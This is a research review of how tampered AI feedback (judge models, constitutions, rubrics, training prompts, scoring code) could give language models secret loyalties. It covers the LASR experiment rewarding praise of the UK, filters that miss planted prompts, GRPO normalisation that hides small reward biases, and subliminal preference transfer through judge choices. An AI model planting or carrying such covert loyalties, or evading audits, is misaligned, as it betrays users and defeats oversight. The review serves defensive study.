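# Compromised AI feedback as a route to secretly loyal language models

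## How AI feedback trains a model, and what a secret loyalty is

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to behave like a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, the answers are scored, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People used to supply the judgments behind these scores, but other language models now supply many of them. The scores, choices and critiques these models produce are called AI feedback.

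An employee of an AI company might have no access to the weights of the model in training, but still look after the model that scores its answers or the written principles that the scoring model applies. If the scores began to slightly favor answers that suit a particular politician, company or government, training would push the weights towards those answers, because the algorithm uses biased scores in the same way as unbiased ones. This could leave the finished model with a hidden loyalty that lasts into deployment, or it might produce only a crude bias that the first round of testing exposes. The outcome depends on the details of how AI feedback works, and on what one means by loyalty.

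### From an answer to an update

Training with AI feedback involves a policy, which is the model being trained, and a judge, which is the model that scores or compares the policy's answers. The judge usually works from a text that describes a good answer. Developers call this text a constitution if it sets out general principles and a rubric if it lists criteria for a single prompt.

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, or several. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the principles, and returns a verdict. Ordinary software converts the verdict into a single number, the reward. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. Many current algorithms count a reward as high or low relative to the rewards for the policy's other answers to the same prompt.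 After many rounds, the policy tends to write the sort of answer that the judge favours.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the arithmetic for the rubric version. Write $x$ for the prompt and $o$ for the policy's answer. The rubric is a list of $K$ criteria, and criterion $k$ carries a weight $w_k$. For each criterion the judge returns a verdict $z_k$, either True or False, and the reward is

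$$r = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K}{W^{+}}$$

where $W^{+}$ is the sum of the positive weights alone. Take a medical question whose rubric gives 3 points for an accurate dose, 2 for plain language and 1 for advice on when to see a doctor, and takes away 2 for padding. An answer that is accurate, plain and padded, and leaves out the doctor, earns (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5. Without the padding it would have earned about 0.83.

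The training algorithm receives only the 0.5 score. The reasons for it remain in the judge's records, if anyone kept them. The policy update would be the same whether the answer received 0.5 on its merits or because somebody had changed a weight.

### Constitutional AI

Before 2022, developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compared pairs of answers, and developers used tens of thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any new answer a score. They then trained the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the best-known form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). This method still used people to judge helpfulness but used a model to judge harm. For harm, people supplied only a short list of principles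 and a few worked examples.

Their method begins with supervised learning, in which a model imitates example answers. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that invited harmful answers, which it usually produced. They then drew one of 16 principles at random and had the model use it to criticise and rewrite its own answer. They collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

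Reinforcement learning follows. The model from the supervised phase wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge saw both in a multiple-choice question with a randomly drawn principle: which answer is less harmful, A or B? Instead of recording just the letter, the researchers read off the probability that the judge gave to each letter and rescaled the pair to sum to one:

$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

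A judge that gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2 thus produced a label of 0.75 for A, which preserved some of the judge's uncertainty. A reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy was trained against the reward model. The principles therefore influenced the policy through two models, the judge that made the choices and the reward model that learned to predict them.

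Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison slightly favored the new model because the workers were told to prefer answers that engage over answers that evade, while the older models were trained on human labels collected when the instructions had probably rewarded evasion.

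Some side observations matter more for the question of tampering than the main result does. With too much training, the policy became harsh towards users and began telling them, in most of its answers to hostile prompts, that they were valid, valued and cared for. When the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, behaviour seemed to improve, though they assessed this only by eye. When they let the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers until they capped those probabilities. The wording of the principles and a small piece of code applied to the judge's output therefore both affected the finished policy. These changes were well meant and concerned the policy's general manners, which is very different from making it loyal to someone.

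A constitution also influences the policy differently in each phase. In supervised learning, it shapes the text that the policy learns to copy. In reinforcement learning, the judge only scores answers sampled from the policy, so it cannot reward a behaviour that never appears in them. Bai and colleagues included the supervised phase partly for this reason, to shift the policy's answers beforehand so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration. Anyone trying to instil an unusual loyalty through the judge alone would face the same obstacle.

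One of their arguments for a constitution was transparency, since anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. That seems right, but relying on so few principles also concentrates influence in them. Banerjee (2025), in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, thought an attacker was unlikely to succeed by corrupting human raters, because the raters are anonymous and the attempt would probably leave a paper trail. For AI feedback, Banerjee identified the constitution or model spec (a developer's written account of how its model should behave) as the target instead, but gave no experimental evidence for this.

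### AI feedback in 2026

Developers now use several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, rewards that software can verify (for example, by checking a mathematical answer against a known solution) and rubric rewards, in which a judge checks an answer against explicit criteria. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work, where no answer key exists, but they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

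A separate model often writes the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) introduces a system in which a rubric generator reads only the instruction and proposes criteria. The judge then tests each answer against them, running Python code for mechanical constraints and using its own reasoning for questions of meaning. A criterion such as "balanced" or "well argued" leaves much more room for a slant than a word count performed by a program, which leaves little. Because the rubric generator is itself a trained model, a reviewer who read only the developer's written principles would miss one source of the criteria.

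Anthropic still builds on the 2022 method, with a much longer constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published with it, Claude itself uses the text to produce several kinds of training data, including example answers in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. The policy is therefore trained both to imitate examples and to satisfy judgments based on the constitution, much as it was with the shorter one in 2022. People also still provide feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions synthetic data from other models and workers on outside platforms who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

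### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the principal, which might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the research organisation Forethought, summarises the paper and adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, a condition the short definition leaves implicit.

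In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's information about its own origins. From the outside the behaviour looked like a loyalty, and nobody had disclosed it. If xAI's account is correct, it was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because no one had installed it. An auditor who finds such a pattern therefore can't yet conclude that anyone intended it.

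Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on its loyalty. At the narrow end, it acts only on a specific cue the attacker chose, and at the broad end, it continuously looks for chances to help the principal. Action breadth is the range of actions the model can take, from one pre-specified act to whatever its own judgment suggests. A model that recommends a certain firm's product whenever a user asks about one type of software is low on both dimensions, while one that weighs every task for its usefulness to a foreign ministry and chooses its own means is high on both. Mixed cases are possible, such as a model that acts only on a set occasion but then decides for itself what to do.

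A model with a narrow loyalty acts on it only under set conditions and in a limited way, while a model with a broad loyalty decides for itself when and how to act. To teach a narrow loyalty, a judge would have to reward one recognisable kind of answer, which is an ordinary training task. To teach a broad one, it would have to get the policy to pursue a general aim in situations that no judge ever scored, and to keep quiet about that aim where acting on it would be rash. Researchers have already built narrow loyalties for study by fine-tuning models directly on chosen examples, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

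Ordinary political bias is one of several problems that are easy to confuse with a secret loyalty, but a biased model may serve nobody in particular. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They concede that bias is harder to remove than to find, and that people disagree about what counts as neutral.

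If a developer discloses a loyalty by writing in its public model spec that the model favours the developer's interests, customers can leave and regulators and journalists can object. Kwon and colleagues think these pressures may be able to deal with open loyalties, whereas secret ones are designed to escape them.

The line between secret loyalties and backdoors is less settled. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and it may do damage without benefiting any identifiable party. Banerjee's definition of a secret loyalty excludes a model that merely drops its restrictions when it reads a password. Kwon and colleagues' plane includes fixed triggers, at the narrow end of activation breadth, provided that the resulting behaviour serves a principal. On their usage, a planted behaviour can therefore be both a backdoor and a narrow loyalty. Banerjee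 and Aarne keep the categories separate but attribute the difference more to the model's capability than to the attacker's technique. The same corrupted data that gives a weak model a simple reflex might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues by its own planning.

Accidental misalignment means that training has produced aims nobody chose, and these are hard to look for because they could be almost anything. A secret loyalty, by contrast, serves a particular person or institution, and fairly few people and institutions have both the motive and the means to plant one. Kwon and colleagues think this helps defenders, because an auditor can name the likely beneficiaries and test a model for favouritism towards them.

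### What an attacker might control, and who might do it

The feedback pipeline is everything that turns a policy's answers into a training signal. The phrase "control of the judge" covers at least five parts of it without distinguishing them, and a company may well assign those parts to different people or groups.

- The constitution text. It bears on every judgment made under it, and at Anthropic it also guides the writing of training examples.
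- The judge's weights. A judge with altered weights could apply a perfectly sound constitution in a slanted way, and someone who read only the constitution would find nothing wrong.
- The judge's instructions, meaning the wording around the principles: how the question is put and which worked examples come with it. Bai and colleagues supplied such examples for the critiques as well as for the comparisons.
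- The training prompts. They determine the subjects on which the policy earns any reward at all. Bai and colleagues had a model write 965,442 additional prompts for their reinforcement learning, far more than anyone would read one by one.
- The scoring code, which weights the verdicts, combines them and caps extreme values before the policy's update.

An employee who is allowed to edit one of these parts may have no access to the others. Colleagues can read a change to the constitution because it is written in prose, but they would need tests or file comparisons to detect a change to a judge's weights. Only experiments can determine how far each part, alone or together with another, could carry a loyalty into the policy.

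Four kinds of attacker recur in discussions of the threat. The insider is an employee, perhaps a junior one, who has hands-on access to the training pipeline and acts from ideology, a grievance or self-interest. The executive has authority over the people who run the pipeline, and often over its security rules. The state-recruited employee has the same legitimate access as any colleague but works for an intelligence service. The supplier is outside the company and provides part of the pipeline, such as the judge.

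Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely, and they note that the two overlap when a state recruits an insider. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later essay, ranks company leaders and state actors highest. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker, acting alone or with people. These rankings are based on access and motive, and no one has a large enough record of past cases to check them.

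Banerjee and Aarne also argue that tampering with post-training data generally requires inside access, because most of that data is private. An outside company that supplies the judge model is an exception, because its model's scores shape what the policy learns. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, split 80/20 between training and validation, in which the entire reward came from one of Google's Gemini models. The judging cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then slipped back. To test whether the gain depended on the judge, the researchers had an OpenAI model grade new answers from the untrained policy and from the policy at step 25. The result pointed the same way, but they called it inconclusive because the answers and the judge had both changed. Nothing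 suggests that anyone tampered with the Gemini model, but the check could not show how much of the result was specific to it.

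## An experiment with a judge that rewards praise of a country

The closest test so far of whether a biased judge can bias the model it trains comes from LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI. In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give shorter answers, while a second score in the same run rewarded it for praising the United Kingdom. In parallel runs, the second score rewarded praise of turkeys (the birds) instead.

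The researchers considered an attacker who works inside an AI company and can edit the training data or the judge's instructions. The attacker could also be a misaligned model that the company uses as a judge. They set three conditions for a realistic attack: the training run has to achieve a legitimate aim (here, brevity), the model's general ability has to hold up, and neither the data nor the finished model may reveal the attack. They argue that developers would catch an attack that broke these conditions, which would make it irrelevant to real security.

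### Three scores and a changed set of prompts

Each answer received three scores. A formula based on length gave shorter answers higher scores. A judge scored the answer's attitude to the target from −1 for hostility to +1 for enthusiastic praise, with 0 for an answer that never mentioned it. Another judge scored coherence, so that the policy could not earn reward with short, incoherent praise.

The researchers deliberately kept the praise score separate because they wanted to show that a model can learn an official task and a covert one together under some reward. This is a weaker claim than saying an insider could alter a single working judge to reward both tasks without anyone noticing.

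They changed the questions as well as the scores. They took 500 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training assistants, and replaced a share of them with prompts that invite talk about the target. They wrote some of these themselves. For the UK, they also tried a version that used only prompts already in Alpaca. They couldn't do the same for turkeys because Alpaca contains too few prompts about them.

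For comparison, the researchers attacked the same model by direct fine-tuning, with 10,000 example answers and no judge. Gemma itself wrote the answers under instructions to be brief and to love the target, and the researchers deleted every answer that openly referred to the target. The method builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them.

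### How the scores become an update

The reward runs used group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, one of the algorithms that compare each answer with a group of the policy's answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The sign and size of the advantage determine whether the update raises or lowers the answer's probability, and how strongly. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point.

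Suppose the policy answers a question about holidays four times. In this simplified example, the judge gives each answer 1 point for brevity and 1 point for praising Britain, and doesn't score coherence.

| Answer | Reward, brevity only | Advantage | Reward, brevity and praise | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, praises Britain | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Brief, no mention | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
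| Long, praises Britain | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long, no mention | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

With both scores counted, the mean is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 and the top answer's advantage is 1 / 0.71 = 1.41. The brief answer that doesn't mention Britain is no longer reinforced, and the long answer that praises Britain is no longer penalised. The policy still learns to be brief, because the most favoured answer is short and the least favoured one is long. A developer who watched only the word count would therefore not notice anything wrong.

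The division by $\sigma$ matters more as training goes on. Once all four answers are brief, brevity no longer affects their relative scores. If only one of them praises Britain, its advantage is 1.73 whether the judge gave a whole point for the praise or a tenth of a point, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the bonus. A reviewer who searched the scores for large distortions could therefore miss a small one that mattered. Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that this variant leaves out the division, so a small bonus stays small.

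The bias entered the LASR runs through the judge model, not through GRPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, but that description applies to the version in which a fixed rule supplies the reward and no preference labels are used. The LASR runs rewarded brevity with a fixed rule but praise with a judge model.

### What the policy never says

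If the policy never praises Britain, the praise judge has no praise to reward. Bai and colleagues had tried to reduce the same problem with their supervised phase.

Bay and Yearick analyze this for right-or-wrong scoring. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, this happens to a group of size $G$ with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. In the LASR runs, a group with no mention of Britain could still train the model to be brief, but it provided no training signal about Britain.

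The same arithmetic gives a feel for how hard a rare subject is to reward. As an illustration only, let $p$ be the probability that an answer mentions the target. A group of eight contains at least one mention with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

which is about 15% at $p = 0.02$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.001$. These values of $p$ are close to the share of Alpaca samples that mention the UK (2.2%) and turkeys (0.1%), though Gemma may have raised either subject more or less often than that. The study drew larger groups, which helps somewhat. On the other hand, the formula spreads mentions evenly over all prompts, whereas real ones bunch together. A question about the history of railways may bring up Britain nearly every time and a sorting exercise never will, so fewer groups contain a mention than the formula suggests.

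The study therefore changed the training prompts too. Draganov and colleagues expect the judge's influence to depend on the share of prompts that let the policy bring up the target and earn the biased reward.

Other experiments have run into the same limit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for producing a particular quotation. Models with no tendency to produce it never did so during training, so they earned no reward and did not learn it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in a puzzle world where the researchers knew the right move and how likely each model was to try it. When the right move was rare, a run learned it either everywhere or not at all, and the expected number of groups in which the move won predicted which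 would happen. At about 35 such groups, a run was as likely to learn the move as not. If that number held for Gemma, the illustration above would need roughly 235 groups in total at $p = 0.02$ and nearly 4,400 at $p = 0.001$. It may well not hold, since their largest model had 85 million parameters.

Once a habit appears in a fair share of a model's answers, training can make it much more common. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, first fine-tuned a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and training on those rankings raised the share containing the word from about 19% to 100%. Yet between near-identical answers, one with the word and one without, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time. The word spread because better answers tended to contain it, and the effect disappeared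 when the researchers removed that correlation. An auditor who finds a bias after AI feedback therefore can't assume that it came from the judge.

Researchers disagree about how firm the limit is. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work for and against the claim that reinforcement learning can give a model knowledge that its starting version lacks. The dispute hardly matters for the LASR experiment, because any chat model can praise Britain when a user asks it to, though it seldom does so unasked.

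The limit also leaves open how far a lesson spreads once the judge has something to reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. They taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with various judges supplying the reward. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and one strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training with this judge, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capital questions that it had previously answered correctly and had not been trained on. It still knew most of the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused questions right.

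To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed only them, by hand, in a more lenient setting. When they accepted all twelve answers, the model refused questions about 5% of the unseen capitals, and when they rejected all twelve, it refused 90%. The loss barely showed in overall accuracy and refusal rates. It also occurred when five judges decided by majority vote, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

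Twelve verdicts in 750 is 1.6%, far below the share of planted prompts that the LASR team needed. The gap makes sense given the sampling limit, because every prompt's instructions offered "I don't know" as a reply and the policy could easily produce it. Yue and Vance's result covers only short factual answers. They also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, and whether the result extends to such tasks remained open.

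### How much bias the LASR runs produced

Draganov and colleagues measured the bias with two sets of 50 questions. The first set asked the model, in varied wording, to name its favourite country or animal in one word. The original Gemma never named either target, the UK or turkeys. The second set asked the model to choose between the target and an alternative, and the original Gemma chose the target about 20% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as a success if, at some point in training, the model named the target in 20% of the first set or chose it in 40% of the second.

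After 120 training steps, both the reward attack and the fine-tuning attack had raised the comparison score above 40% for both targets. The favourites score rose only for turkeys under the reward attack and for the UK under fine-tuning. The judge that rewarded praise of the UK therefore got the model to side with the UK about twice as often when a question forced a choice, but did not make the UK its favourite country. A model scoring just above 40% would still prefer the other country more often than not. With only 50 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

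The reward attack succeeded once planted prompts made up 25% of the data, while fine-tuning needed 75%. In the reward attack, UK prompts selected from Alpaca worked about as well at 50% of the data as purpose-written prompts did at 25%.

The gap between the 25% figure for feedback and the 75% figure for fine-tuning is weak evidence about which route an attacker would find easier in general. It makes feedback look more efficient, but the percentages count different things. The 25% is 125 of 500 prompts, which the policy answered repeatedly, while the 75% is 7,500 of 10,000 finished answers. The planted prompts also steered towards the target fairly openly, whereas the researchers had removed every open reference to it from the fine-tuning answers. Finally, the researchers don't describe limiting the praise score to the planted prompts, so answers to the ordinary prompts may have received biased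 rewards too.

All the attacks made the model's answers much shorter, as intended. They also lowered its score on MMLU Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. This conflicts with the researchers' own condition that an attack must leave general ability intact, because a developer would notice a drop of that size and might investigate. The researchers do not say how much of the drop the judge's bias caused. Training a model to answer in as few words as possible may hurt it on questions that require step-by-step reasoning. If so, training with an unbiased judge would also lower the score, and the drop would not reveal the attack.

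### Filtering the training data

The team then tested three filters that a defender might use to remove the planted material before training. In the first, a language model looked for suspicious themes in the data and flagged the samples that fitted them. A word-frequency filter flagged samples containing words that were far more common in the data than in a clean reference set. A semantic filter flagged samples that were closer in meaning to one another than to the reference set. As a baseline, the team removed 10% of the samples at random.

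The table shows the share of planted samples each method removed and, in brackets, the share of clean samples it removed by mistake. The fine-tuning sets contained no clean samples.

| Method | Rewards: UK, written prompts | Rewards: UK, Alpaca prompts | Rewards: turkeys | Fine-tuning: UK | Fine-tuning: turkeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random removal | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) | 7% (11%) | 10% | 10% |
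| Language-model reviewer | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) | 19% (0%) | 10% | 4% |
| Word frequency | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) | 32% (1%) | 6% | 2% |
| Semantic | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) | 68% (1%) | 7% | 16% |

The filters were selective against the written UK prompts, removing few clean samples, but they missed about nine in ten of the planted ones. These rates imply that planted prompts make up near 25% of the data reaching the policy after random removal, and about 23% after the best filter. For turkeys, the semantic filter would cut the share from 25% to around 10%. Prompts about turkeys stand out because ordinary data rarely mentions them, but that scarcity also makes a judge dependent on planted prompts. An insider promoting an obscure company or a minor politician would likewise have to rely on planted prompts that are easier to detect, while an insider promoting a large country would not.

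Making the filters stricter can remove legitimate training data, because both filters detect unusual data and legitimate data is often unusual. The researchers tested both filters on a clean set of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. At a setting meant to flag 10% of clean samples, the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of the requests and the semantic filter flagged 13.6%.

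For the two UK reward attacks, Draganov and colleagues report scores for eight runs trained on filtered data. In all eight, the comparison score ended between 14% and 37%, below the threshold for a successful attack. Random removal also left scores below the threshold, at 31% and 20%, even though it hardly alters the planted share and should not have stopped the attacks. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the filters worked, and the researchers accept that the attacks may have failed by chance in these runs. The filters consistently beat random removal only for turkeys.

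The MMLU Pro scores of the same eight runs also suggest that chance affected the results. They range from 19% to 57%, although no filter removed more than about a fifth of the prompts. With that much variation between runs, the success of any single run is weak evidence, and so is the exact figure of 25%. The effect is still probably real, since the bias grew with the share of planted prompts and the favourites score for turkeys rose from zero. Repeating each attack several times would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

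All three filters examined the training data, and nobody examined the judge. The attack would have been easy to spot there in this experiment, because the judge was explicitly instructed to score affection for the target. An attacker with access to only the prompts or only the judge could not have carried out the full attack that the team tested, which is one reason to have different people control them.

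### From a fondness to a loyalty

Someone installed this bias on purpose, as the definition of a secret loyalty requires, and a government might welcome a model that speaks well of its country. The bias otherwise has little in common with a secret loyalty. In the tests, the trained model expressed a warmer attitude to the UK when a question called for an opinion. Nobody gave it a task in which it could have put British interests ahead of a user's, for example by slanting its advice or passing on information.

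The bias also had no trigger and did not depend on the situation. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this consistent kind of bias, and the 50 questions used to measure success here would work equally well as an audit. The researchers left auditing the finished models for future work.

*Insider Training* measured success by whether the model named Britain as its favourite country, so a model that favoured Britain but had learned to hide it would have named France and counted as a failed attack. Open praise earned the most reward, so the policy had no incentive to hide its preference. The sampling limit would also apply to concealment, because a judge can reinforce discretion only if the policy sometimes shows it in answers that the judge scores. *Insider Training* provides no evidence on whether a judge could teach the selective discretion that a broad loyalty needs.

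It is also unknown whether the preference would last through further training, because each run ended with the biased stage and the team tested the resulting model. A commercial developer may follow one stage of post-training with others that use different prompts and judges. A mild preference might fade during those stages, or it might persist because nothing in them counteracts it.

In a later paper, *Phantom Transfer*, the same team (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) names secret loyalties as the motive for its threat model, tests more targets and more models, and adds audits of the finished models. But the team attacks only through fine-tuning data, and it lists reinforcement learning among the things it did not test.

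## A judge that passes on preferences through its choices alone

The judge in the LASR Labs experiment could reward praise of Britain only when the policy wrote some, so the researchers had to add prompts about Britain. Other experiments suggest that a judge can sometimes pass on a bias even when the policy writes nothing related to it. In these experiments the policy writes only numbers or invented words, and a biased judge chooses between its answers or scores them. Training on that feedback makes the policy slightly more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, although no training prompt or answer mentions animals.

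### Traits in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the underlying effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

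The effect can be large but fragile. In one set of runs by Nief and colleagues, training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 9% to 50%. The share was 20% or less when the system prompt in testing differed from the one used in training.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers adjusts its weights, and under certain mathematical conditions they move in the same direction as the teacher's did, so the student also comes to favour cats.

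On this account, unrelated models should not pass traits to each other, and several tests found that they didn't. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer of a liking for owls from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for a skill. A Qwen teacher that counted letters well improved a Qwen student's counting through unrelated text, but a student from another family stayed at about 9.5% accuracy.

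Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, though in the number tests it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. With much richer feedback, in which the teacher supplied its full probabilities for every next token of the student's own writing, a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but it helps a great deal when the feedback carries little information, as a judge's scores and choices do.

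### A judge that chooses between lists of numbers

In ordinary subliminal learning the biased model writes the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, let the unbiased model write it and gave the biased one only the choice between answers. Policy and judge were two copies of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The researchers told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas, and scored each continuation by how much this instruction raised its probability:

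$$\Delta = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{biased judge}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral judge})$$

A list to which the biased judge assigned twice the probability that the neutral judge did would score log 2, or about 0.69. The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. This produced 50,000 pairs for each preference dataset.

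The researchers either fine-tuned the policy on up to 10,000 preferred answers or trained it on up to 30,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

In one control, a neutral judge made the choices. In the other, the researchers reversed the biased judge's pairs, so the policy learned from the answers the judge had ranked last. If the choices carried the preference, reversing them should push the policy away from the animal.

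They measured the result with 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about the policy's favourite animal, with five animals as options. The table gives the change in preference for the target animal compared with the neutral control, apparently in percentage points of probability. The gap is the difference between the results of training on the judge's choices and training on their reverse.

| Animal and method | Judge's choices | Reversed choices | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
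| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, fine-tuning | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Cat, DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion, fine-tuning | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Lion, DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda, fine-tuning | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Panda, DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

In the first round, all twelve shifts go in the expected direction. Under DPO, they are substantial for cats and lions but very small for pandas. The reversed runs are the best evidence, because general damage from training on numbers would not change direction when the labels were reversed.

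For the second round, the trained policies wrote new lists and the judge chose again. The paper's abstract says the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but this is true only of fine-tuning. Under DPO, which had produced the large effects, the gap shrank for all three animals. Even with fine-tuning, the cat model trained on the judge's choices did not move any further (+0.90, then +0.89), and the gap grew because the reversed model moved away. These results don't establish that the bias compounds with every round.

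Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, which slightly understates its capacity. A judge that picks the best and worst of five answers has 20 possible choices, so it can convey about 4.3 bits per prompt, still far less than a teacher's full text.

The bigger reservation is that the judge never stated a choice. The researchers calculated its "choices" from the probabilities of whole answers, with and without the bias, and few working judges operate like that. When they asked the judge which of two lists better matched its inner preferences and used the probability of each reply, much as Bai and colleagues did in 2022, the method failed. The model trained on the judge's choices should have beaten the model trained on the reversed choices on most questions, but it did so on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Fine-tuning the judge to favour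 the animal improved the results for lions and pandas, but not for cats. The clean result therefore required control over both the judge's instructions and how the pipeline computes a preference.

### From choices to scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a hidden preference could also pass through rewards in GRPO, the algorithm used in the LASR runs. Small Llama and Qwen policies wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the probability a judge assigned to it. Kim and Choi trained the policies in pairs, using judges that favoured different animals, and compared the two policies in each pair. This comparison cancelled out the effects of anything both judges rewarded, such as correct formatting.

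The preference passed from judge to policy in 17 of 48 combinations of policy, judge, type of text and pair of animals, at a 5% false-discovery rate, and always in the judge's direction. In two of these combinations, the researchers then removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. The policies trained as far as before, but the preference no longer passed. This is good evidence that the judge's hidden preference, and not some side effect of training, caused the policies' preference.

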